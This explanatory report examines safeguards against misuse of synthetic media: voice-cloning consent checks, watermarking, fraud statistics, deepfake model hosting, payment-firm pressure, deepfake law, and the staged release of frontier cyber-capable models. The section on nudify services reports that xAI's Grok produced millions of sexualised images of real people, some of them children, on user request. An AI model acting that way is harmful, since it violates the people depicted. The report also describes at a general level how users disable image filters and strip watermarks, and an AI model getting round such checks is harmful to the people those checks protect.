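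ElevenLabs later introduced a check for its "professional" clones in which customers read a text aloud. These clones need much more audio than its instant clones, which customers in 2025 could make from a short sample after ticking a box. For preventing fraud, the stricter check is on the wrong kind of clone, because an impostor is much more likely to have a short sample than a long one.

ElevenLabs now forbids scams, cloning without consent and the cloning of children's voices. It also tries to stop users from cloning the voices of certain public figures, which it calls "no-go voices". These policies appear in a letter of April 16, 2026 from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), where she is the senior Democrat.

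A list of forbidden voices can protect a few hundred politicians but not the whole public. If a program wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, checking each new customer's sample against 500 forbidden voices would wrongly block about 5% of customers. A list of 100,000 voices would wrongly block nearly all of them. The company would also need a recording of everyone it wanted to protect. For a private person, a consent check is more practical because the company makes only one comparison.

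### Consumer Reports tests six products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its testers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio with each. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom voice and Resemble AI $1, while the other four charged nothing.

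In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse*, Consumer Reports found that only Descript's consent statement was somewhat effective, and that it too had limits. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got it to accept an existing one. Consumer Reports called for a technical means of confirming a speaker's consent and suggested that products with minimal safeguards might break existing consumer protection law. It also wanted companies to find out who their customers were, because most of the six did little to check.

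Using an unknown employee's voice made this a good test of how well the products protect ordinary people. ElevenLabs' list of forbidden voices might have included a politician, but it does not include the relatives whom fraudsters imitate. The test covered only the cloning step, so a company that let the testers through might still have noticed a fraudulent script later and closed the account. The test also did not measure how many customers abused any of the six products.

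Consumer Reports does not appear to have repeated the test. The news site Proof examined eight cloning services in June 2024 and also found that most made little or no effort to confirm consent. Hassan relied on both investigations in 2026, but neither can show what the companies have changed since.

Some companies check what a customer wants to say as well as whose voice it is. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, report that Synthesia, which makes videos with synthetic presenters, moderates content when a customer creates it instead of leaving moderation to social networks. A voice company could do the same with scripts that ask for bail money or a bank password. But a film about fraud may contain the same sentences as a real fraud. A fraudster can also have the voice read an innocent script and then ask for the money by text message.

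### Hiding a mark in the sound

In 2024 Robin San Roman and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published AudioSeal, a watermarking method designed for cloned speech. It consists of two neural networks. A generator G takes a recording s and produces a very faint sound, which the program adds to the recording:

marked recording = s + G(s)

A detector then checks for the faint sound by estimating the probability that each sample carries it, at 16,000 samples per second of audio. If someone replaces two seconds of a genuine ten-second recording with marked speech, about 32,000 of the 160,000 estimates should be high, and their positions show where the replacement is. This helps detect an edit that changes only a few words, which a single score for the whole recording might miss.

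The researchers trained the generator and detector together. They penalised the generator when listeners would probably hear the mark, which trained it to hide the mark under louder sounds at similar pitches. They penalised the detector when it missed marked samples or flagged unmarked ones. They also altered the audio before passing it to the detector, for instance by compressing it, adding noise or replacing stretches with unmarked sound, so that the generator learned to make marks that survive such changes.

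AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message in a clip, enough for 65,536 different values. A company could use the message to record which version of its model made the clip. A service with millions of customers could not give each one a unique value, so it would need a longer message or have to search its own records for the matching clip.

Finding the mark is good evidence that a clip came from a system that uses AudioSeal, but its absence is evidence of very little, since the recording may be genuine, another program may have made it, or the mark may have been lost. Independent tests suggest that such losses are common. In 2025 Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking methods against a wide range of distortions, including ordinary signal processing, playback through the air and processing by other AI systems, and no method survived them all.

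San Roman and colleagues found that attackers could remove the watermark much more easily if they had the detector, so a company has a reason to keep its detector private. But then journalists and police have to ask the company for help when they want to check a clip. One compromise is a website that checks clips and limits how many each visitor can submit.

An inaudible watermark mainly helps platforms and investigators. TikTok told Leibowicz and Cardona's project, which collected cases of how companies handle synthetic media, that watermarks added by AI toolmakers would greatly help it detect and label synthetic posts. A person who answers a fraudulent call can't hear a hidden mark, and telephones don't normally check for one. An audible warning would help that person, but the voice company Respeecher objected that audible labels could spoil a film for its audience.

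### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved.

Investigators traced the robocalls in two ways. The first was to follow their route through the telephone network. Telephone companies keep records of the calls they pass to one another, and they run a group that uses these records to trace calls. The group traced the robocalls to Lingo Telecom, which had put them on the network, and to its customer, Life Corporation in Texas.

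The security company Pindrop also analysed the sound of the recording and concluded that it had probably been made with ElevenLabs' software. Within days of the primary, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. In February Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Carpenter said it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer admitted ordering the calls and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

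ElevenLabs had started charging for voice cloning a year earlier. This did not prevent the recording, though it may have made the account easier to identify. The company suspended the account only after the calls had gone out and the polls had closed, too late to protect the people who received them. Its list of forbidden voices, introduced later in 2024, would have been more useful if it had recognised Biden's voice.

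On February 8 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them in automated calls. The ruling gave regulators a clear basis for acting against mass calls. It is less relevant to a scam call to one person, such as a grandmother, because that fraud was already illegal.

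The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for using false caller ID, so the fine did not depend on the voice being a clone. Lingo had already agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025. His lawyer had argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not approved its date.

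This case was close to ideal for tracing. Thousands of calls had gone out, several recipients had recordings, the supposed speaker could immediately deny having said the words, and state and federal authorities both wanted to find the source. A family deceived by one call usually has no recording for a company to examine, so police would have to start with the telephone number or the payment, as they would have before voice cloning existed.

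### The FBI's figures

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). People aged 60 and over filed about 14% of these complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

The FBI applies the label "AI related" to any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence, whether it concerns a voice, a fake video, a profile picture or messages written by a chatbot, so these figures are not specific to cloned voices. The table compares losses in these complaints with all the losses people reported for the same crimes.

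| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
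| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. Some of it uses cloned voices of celebrities or executives, but fraudsters also use AI to write thousands of different conversations with possible victims. In business email compromise, fraudsters trick a company into sending money to the wrong account. They may use a cloned voice, as in the 2019 case of the British energy company, or an email written by a chatbot.

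The closest figure to a count of voice-cloning fraud is for "distress" scams, in which someone pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025, less than 1% of the losses in complaints that mention AI. The FBI says the scam uses cloned voices but does not explain how it established that each voice was a clone. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) points out that the scam is older than the technology. Even without cloning, a frightened grandparent may mistake a stranger's voice for a grandchild's.

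The true losses could also be much higher. Victims who never suspect AI don't mention it, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI was involved. The FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so the 2025 total can't show whether fraud using AI has risen or fallen.

Much of the romance fraud would also escape a consent check, because a fraudster who invents a lover can use any attractive voice. Hassan notes in her letter that ElevenLabs offers hundreds of "flirty" voices. Fraudsters can use these without cloning anyone, so the company would have to detect the fraud from the script, the pattern of use or a victim's complaint.

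### The FTC's figures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has figures that go back further but don't track the use of AI. People reported losing $3.5 billion to all kinds of impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020 (FTC, 2026). The agency's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), cites over one million reports about impostors. It breaks down fraud by type of scam, method of payment and how the fraudster made contact, but not by whether a voice was synthetic. Text messages were the most common form of contact, and scams conducted only by text don't involve cloned voices.

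Adding the FBI's and FTC's totals together would count some complaints twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI. The agencies' figures can also show very different trends for the same crime. Reported losses to people posing as government officials rose by 97% between 2024 and 2025 in the FBI's figures, but by 17% in the FTC's. If a consent check had cut these losses by a tenth, nobody could have detected the effect in either agency's figures.

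Underreporting makes changes in fraud harder to measure. The FTC received reports of just over $12 billion in fraud losses for 2024 but estimates that the true figure could be as high as $195.9 billion. If the share of losses that people report rose from 6% to 7%, reported losses would rise by about 17% even if actual losses stayed the same.

### What individual cases can show

These totals show no clear effect from any safeguard. Voice-related reports in the OECD's incident database began rising sharply the month after ElevenLabs restricted free accounts, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the restriction. Nobody appears to have counted clips made with ElevenLabs before and after the change.

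The evidence from individual cases is better but limited. Descript's consent statement gave Consumer Reports' testers more trouble than a tick-box did, so it probably stops some casual attempts. Tracing helped ElevenLabs find and close the account behind the Biden recording. Police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of reports of suspected AI scam calls in 2024. At least two residents were deceived, and one paid $5,000. Their own suspicion may have protected the other people who reported calls, since nothing in Hassan's account suggests that a voice company intervened.

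Hassan asked ElevenLabs, among other things, how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, how many it caught before the clone was made, how many users it had banned for scams, and how often its block on forbidden voices worked. ElevenLabs does not appear to have published the answers. The answers would show how well the company enforces its rules, though a blocked customer could still go to Lovo or download an open model.

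Police could measure that displacement by collecting recordings from fraud cases and asking each company to search its records for matches. Suppose 20 of 100 recordings come from one service in the year before it introduces a consent check, and five of 100 in the year after. The check has made that service less useful to fraudsters, but if the number of frauds has stayed the same, the other 15 have probably moved elsewhere. Recordings made with open models would match no company's records, so investigators could count them only as unidentified.

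## Sexual deepfakes from open image models: what researchers, hosts and law did

The most common abuse of synthetic images is sexual, and two developments in one week of August 2022 made it much easier. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model anyone could download to generate pictures from written descriptions. Days later, Google researchers described DreamBooth, a method for teaching such a model what a particular subject looks like.

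### Teaching an image model one face

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the user's description remains. It learned from pictures on the internet, so it can draw some celebrities by name but not a private person. DreamBooth is a short extra round of training that lets the model draw a new subject. *Text-to-Image Synthesis*, a survey from 2024, explains that the user supplies three to five pictures of the subject, paired with a phrase such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is an otherwise meaningless word. After training, the model draws that dog whenever [V] appears in a description.

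The Google team tested *DreamBooth* (2022) on 21 objects and nine pets. This is the kind of harmless demonstration that the computer vision conference CVPR recommends, but the method works just as well on people, including a user's classmates or colleagues.

Google did not release Imagen, the image model DreamBooth used, so nobody outside the company could run the method as published. But Stable Diffusion was a good enough substitute. On September 6, 12 days after the paper appeared, a programmer opened a public repository for a version that worked with Stable Diffusion, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*. Two weeks later, the programmer was posting improvements.

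Withholding the voice model VALL-E had delayed a downloadable equivalent by about 14 months, largely because somebody had to pay to train one. Reproducing DreamBooth took only a short procedure, which the paper described, because the expensive training was already done and Stability AI had given away the resulting model.

DreamBooth changes all of a model's numbers, so every new subject requires another copy of a very large file. Most people now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on. For a table of numbers W inside the model, the add-on consists of two thin tables, B and A:

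adapted table = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and eight columns, and A has eight rows and 1,000 columns, together they hold only 16,000. A file containing just B and A is small enough to share easily, and anyone with the base model can use it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a good consumer graphics card can be enough to make such a file.

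### Stable Diffusion's licence and filter

Stable Diffusion came with a licence that lets people use and modify the model but forbids, among other things, using it to harass or defame others or to exploit minors. Anyone who distributes a modified version must pass these restrictions on. These terms are stricter than the MIT licence Microsoft chose for the voice model VibeVoice. A sexual deepfake of a classmate would almost certainly breach Stable Diffusion's licence, but somebody has to discover the breach and pursue the user, which is hard when the program runs on a home computer.

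The model also came with the Safety Checker, a filter that examines each finished picture and blocks those that look sexual. A company offering Stable Diffusion on its own servers can keep the filter on, but people who run the model themselves can turn it off.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites' own policies prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting copies on different sites separately. Of these, 1,141 were complete models and the rest were LoRA add-ons. Only 45 of the complete models included the Safety Checker, and the descriptions of eight of those explained how to disable it. This shows that the filter seldom hinders the people it was meant to stop, but it is little evidence of how many ordinary users keep the filter, because the search covered only models advertised for prohibited or restricted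 purposes.

The general-purpose models already had much of the harmful capability. Wang and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to 170 specialised models and the 18 general-purpose models they were built on, then had another AI model rate the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07, while the specialised ones averaged 3.42 on the kind of content they were made for.

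### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute set out to count the downloadable models that depicted real people. They first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large American site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The first had appeared in November 2022, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. One user had uploaded 975. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

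The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and the general AI hosting site Hugging Face, all based on Stable Diffusion or its newer rival Flux. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, 96% of whom appeared to be women. People often cite this percentage alongside the figure of 35,000 models, but it comes from the smaller set. The larger set is probably similarly skewed, since 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted women.

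The number of models used to make sexual images is harder to determine. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide a model's purpose. The rule applied to sample pictures on the site but not to images that people could generate at home, so a model of an actress complied if its sample picture was modest. Hugging Face had stricter written rules, which prohibited any content published without the consent of the people shown, but the team still found 197 such models there.

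Download counts are also a loose guide to abuse. Someone who downloads a model may make thousands of pictures with it or none.

Civitai users could also offer a reward for a model or picture they couldn't find. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 public requests of this kind and confirmed that 323, or 7%, asked for depictions of a real person, most often a famous woman. Some of these requests were explicit despite the site's policy.

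### Payment firms and Civitai's ban

Civitai sold memberships and an on-site currency, so it depended on card payment processors. In April 2025, under pressure from them, it banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped people from earning money with the likenesses of real people and made content depicting them harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The changes didn't satisfy the processors, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on May 23.

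On May 22 Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. A copy of its *Policy Update* (2025) describes the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

Civitai had said for years that everyone has a right to their own likeness, while the number of models kept growing. A threat to its income led it to change its policy within about a month.

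Users organised on the chat service Discord to download models before Civitai deleted them, and put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The share that survived was probably larger, because people also kept private copies and used other sites. The surviving models probably accounted for an even larger share of use, since volunteers in a hurry would tend to save the popular ones first.

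Many others moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July 2025 it also restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Hugging Face was less responsive, removing only some of the offending models whose addresses Transformer sent it for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

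Wang and colleagues have the best figures on how models move between hosts, though the figures cover harmful models in general. The day after Civitai's April announcement, an archive site with no published content policy added a very large batch of models from Civitai. About 12% of the harmful models on the archive in 2026 had disappeared from Civitai. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May.

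Those two monthly counts are a poor test of the ban on depicting real people. The ban took effect only in the last days of May, most of the models counted depicted fictional characters or pornography in general, and the researchers could hardly have counted models that Civitai had deleted before they looked. Across all eight sites they found only 935 models of real people. This does not show a fall from the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found, because the researchers searched with a short list of keywords, while Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag.

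Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) noticed in *It Takes a Forum* that users of the anonymous forum 4chan mentioned image models and related tools more often in July and August 2025. The researchers suggest that Civitai's ban had driven some people to the forum. One user complained that people now had to make new celebrity models privately. But the data begin on June 9, after the ban, so they don't show how much activity there was before it.

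The ban also offered little protection to people who had never been the subject of a shared model. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found 24,105 sexual deepfakes on a 4chan request board over 41 days in early 2026. They estimated that 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of the difference is due to the earlier research covering a website that accepted only celebrities. Private individuals are still at risk, because users can now make such images from a single photograph without training a model. A detector attributed about 42% of the still images to the Stable Diffusion family, more than three years after its release.

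### The end of MrDeepFakes

The website in the earlier research was MrDeepFakes, which opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. It closed in early May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or synthetic, of people without their consent.

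Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether these two events reduced activity on three other sites: 4chan and two pornographic forums that they call A and B to avoid advertising them. Each site has sections for deepfakes and sections for other pornography. The researchers used the other sections to estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure, in a method called synthetic control:

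expected posts = w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + ...

The weights w are positive or zero and add up to 1. A program chooses them so the formula matches the deepfake section's activity before the events as closely as possible. Suppose the best match is 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those sections later receive 500 and 1,000 posts in a week, the expected number for the deepfake section is 700. If it receives 900, the estimated effect is 200 extra posts.

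The table shows the average weekly difference between actual and expected activity from the House vote to the end of September 2025. To obtain the p-value, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the events had affected it, and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the original result.

| Section | Measure | Weekly difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
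| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity rose in most of the sections, and the two exceptions on Site B showed no clear change. On 4chan, 86% of sampled opening posts asked for sexual deepfakes, so most of the increase there probably involved them.

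Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events moved activity to other sites, and in places they write that the law caused the increase. That goes further than their evidence. Activity on Site A began to rise in mid-March, weeks before the vote. 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April, and it had so few sections to compare that its p-value could not have been lower than 0.100. More importantly, image and video generators were improving quickly in 2025. Better tools would increase posts in a section for AI images but not in the ordinary pornographic sections used for comparison, so the method would attribute that increase to the law.

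Former MrDeepFakes users also can't easily account for an increase this large. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts on the site, or about 130 a week averaged over seven years. Site A alone gained more than five times that. Unless MrDeepFakes had become far busier towards the end, much of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

The study is much better evidence against a large, lasting fall on these three sites. It can't show how total activity changed, because it doesn't measure how much activity ended when MrDeepFakes closed or how many of its visitors stopped altogether.

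### The Take It Down Act after 2025

President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025, and its criminal provisions applied immediately. The rules for platforms took effect on May 19, 2026. Platforms must give victims a way to report an image and must remove it and any copies within 48 hours. If a platform doesn't, victims can complain to the FTC, according to the agency's advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Newsroom America reported on May 20 that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

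Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan users knew about the criminal provisions in 2025 but were often unimpressed. One asked whether the police had arrested anyone, and another replied that people were posting celebrity deepfakes every day. Some moved to private, encrypted groups, where one user believed that sharing "isn't technically covered in the law".

The Act applies to people who publish images and to the platforms that host them, but not to those who supply the tools, teach others to use them or ask for images. Medeiros and colleagues consider this a serious gap. Of 71 named users who began posting their own fakes during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who shared tools or instructions. This doesn't prove that the help led them to post, since keen beginners are also more likely to ask for it. Extending the law to teaching would be difficult because people also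 use the same instructions to make harmless images, such as pictures of their dog.

Neither this study nor the other two forum studies can test the 48-hour rule, because the last of them stopped collecting data in March 2026, before the rule took effect in May. The rule is meant to shorten the time an image stays online, so counting new deepfakes would not show whether it works. A shorter time matters to the woman in the image even if strangers make just as many images of other people. The FTC could measure the effect by asking platforms how long reported images stayed up before and after the rule began, and how often the same image reappeared.

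### Nudify services and Grok

A nudify service alters an uploaded photograph of a clothed person to make them appear naked. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites. Customers can switch sites in minutes, so any measure of whether the suit reduced abuse would have to include rival sites.

In six Reddit communities, Medeiros and colleagues found posts about 54 nudify apps, and two thirds of the users who mentioned one also posted a link that earned them credit for new customers. When the most popular app reserved the right to cancel these rewards in October 2025, mentions of it collapsed, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credit. Some users moved to other apps.

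The largest known burst of such images came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, rather than from a model with open weights. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them showing children. That is about three a second, and more than 400 times the daily number they found on the 4chan board. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis, however, while Cui and colleagues counted explicit images on the board. Even so, a convenient service with weak safeguards can evidently produce far more abuse than a forum of enthusiasts with unrestricted models.

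Musk joined in at first. After another user got Grok to put a bikini on a well-known picture of the actor Ben Affleck, Musk asked it to replace Affleck's head with his own. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Techdirt. X then restricted the feature in January. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a report that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. Police arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X had reported them. X could report them because Grok runs on the company's own servers.

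Victims have sued xAI, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users. The company also went to court that month to block a new Minnesota law against nudification technology. Techdirt, which has little sympathy for xAI, thinks the company is probably right that the law is too broad to be constitutional. A ban on technology is harder to draft than a ban on publishing an image, because ordinary editing software can also be used to make fake nudes, with more effort.

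### How the results compare

Google's decision to keep Imagen private delayed a public version of DreamBooth by less than a month. Stable Diffusion's licence and filter have had no measured effect. Payment firms, by contrast, got the host of the largest collection of ready-made models of real people to remove it within weeks, and then got one of that host's main competitors to impose restrictions.

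The payment firms had this effect because Civitai needed them every day and they could withdraw their service at any time. Stability AI, by contrast, gave up its influence over users when it released the weights. An ethics committee at a conference has even less influence, because it reviews a paper only once.

It is less clear how long the effect lasted. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports searches from May 2026 which suggest that hosting sites, particularly Civitai, still carried many models for making sexual images without consent. The searches used coded terms and did not establish how many of the models depicted real people. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the non-profit AI Forensics tested popular image tools on Hugging Face and found that the site also remained a problem.

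Removing the models from Civitai made them harder to find, but no count shows that people then made fewer deepfakes. The added difficulty should matter most to people who can't make a model themselves. There seem to be many of them, since Medeiros and colleagues found 17,702 requests for images on 4chan, of which only 62 received an image in a direct reply. Their software probably missed some replies, but most people who asked evidently didn't get an image. Some of them will have used a nudify service instead.

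Pressure from payment firms is also a crude way to prevent abuse. The firms are not accountable to voters, and Civitai satisfied them by removing respectable portraits along with the material for abuse. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring proof of the subject's consent. That rule would have protected the same women and still allowed an actor to have a model of his own face, but it would have cost Civitai much more to run.

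Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they ban, so that a file deleted from one site can't be uploaded to another. Fingerprints would miss altered files, but the archive that took in Civitai's models would be an easy place to start, because many of its download links led to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 files that the researchers traced.

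## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI labs

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, must decide what to release, to whom and when, as Microsoft did with VALL-E and Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion. Between 2018 and 2020, as deepfakes spread, three groups of researchers made general arguments about such decisions. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a new model only to people who defend software, so those arguments can now be compared with events.

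### Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker first and disclose the flaw publicly later. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments hold for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

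The effect of publishing on misuse depends on what attackers and defenders each gain from it. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it, so publication mainly helps attackers who can apply a method but could not have invented it. A paper's ideas mainly help other strong research groups, code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help anyone who can't afford the training. Defenders gain only if a good defence exists and they can spread it widely.

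Programmers can usually fix software flaws, often within weeks, and automatic updates carry the fixes to users. Cloned voices are much harder to defend against. The fraudsters who imitated a chief executive in 2019 exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant share of AI research. They consider only security, so the scientific and economic benefits could still justify publishing.

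The developers of Grover, a fake-news generator built to study the threat, argued for openness because malicious people could easily build their own and defenders need to know how an attack works. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that a government with its own AI researchers may not need published research, but many less capable wrongdoers do. They add that the defenders are often companies like Facebook, which could work out the same findings themselves.

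They are less convincing when they answer the argument that somebody else will soon publish anyway. They advise researchers to set that argument aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a good way to design a conference rule, but a single company can't decide for the field. Microsoft withheld VALL-E, for example, but a mostly academic team released VoiceCraft 14 months later.

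### Options between open and closed

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, assume that a capability becomes harmful in stages. Malicious people have to hear about it, get it working and find it worth the effort. When they wrote, Face2Face had been public for three years, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, and they thought this made harm vastly less likely. Once a tool is easy to use and abusers benefit from it, restricting it becomes much harder. They call this the "access ratchet", and the history of Stable Diffusion fits it well.

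If harm develops in stages, a delay at any stage can help, and researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can release a paper without code, wait until somebody else publishes, or give access only to approved applicants. Ovadya and Whittlestone don't recommend one option for every case. They want outside experts to assess risky work. They also want shared institutions to vet applicants, because researchers at the time often vetted them with a web search.

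Ovadya and Whittlestone also set out the main objections. Two harmless results can combine into a dangerous one, and a field can advance so gradually that no single paper seems worth withholding. A group that ignores agreed limits gains an advantage over those that respect them. Restrictions also concentrate power in the few labs that keep the best models, and they may alarm the public without good reason. They suggest that outside bodies could manage common release standards. Labs would then no longer decide alone, but the standards would not bind a lab that refused to take part.

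### Peer review as a gate

In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018), which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes at length, Hecht and colleagues observe that computing researchers habitually describe the benefits of their work and leave out the harms. Researchers already need reviewers' approval to publish, so Hecht and colleagues propose that reviewers require them to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

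When NeurIPS made societal impact statements compulsory, it got thin answers, and SIGGRAPH's Ethics clause takes effect only after the program exists. Hecht and colleagues partly anticipated the timing problem, because they wanted reviewers to require impact statements in research proposals too. A funder can refuse money before anyone builds anything. But neither conference review nor funding review affects a company that pays for its own research and announces the result on its website.

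### Claude Mythos Preview and its release

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described it as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. It extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

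*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examines whether Mythos Preview was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. A combined score from about 15 tests puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of those tests measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much less clear. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so defenders may have found more flaws partly because they searched harder. If older models could have found many of the same flaws, the restriction mattered mainly because it kept attackers from using a model that was good at writing exploits.

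The restriction lasted nine weeks if it ended on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. No comparable model was available without Anthropic's supervision until the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about the end of August, a little under five months after the April announcement. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

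Z.ai had also restricted its model at first, letting selected security partners test GLM-5.3 and delaying the release of the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register to use their most capable models for security work. By October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

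### What defenders found and fixed

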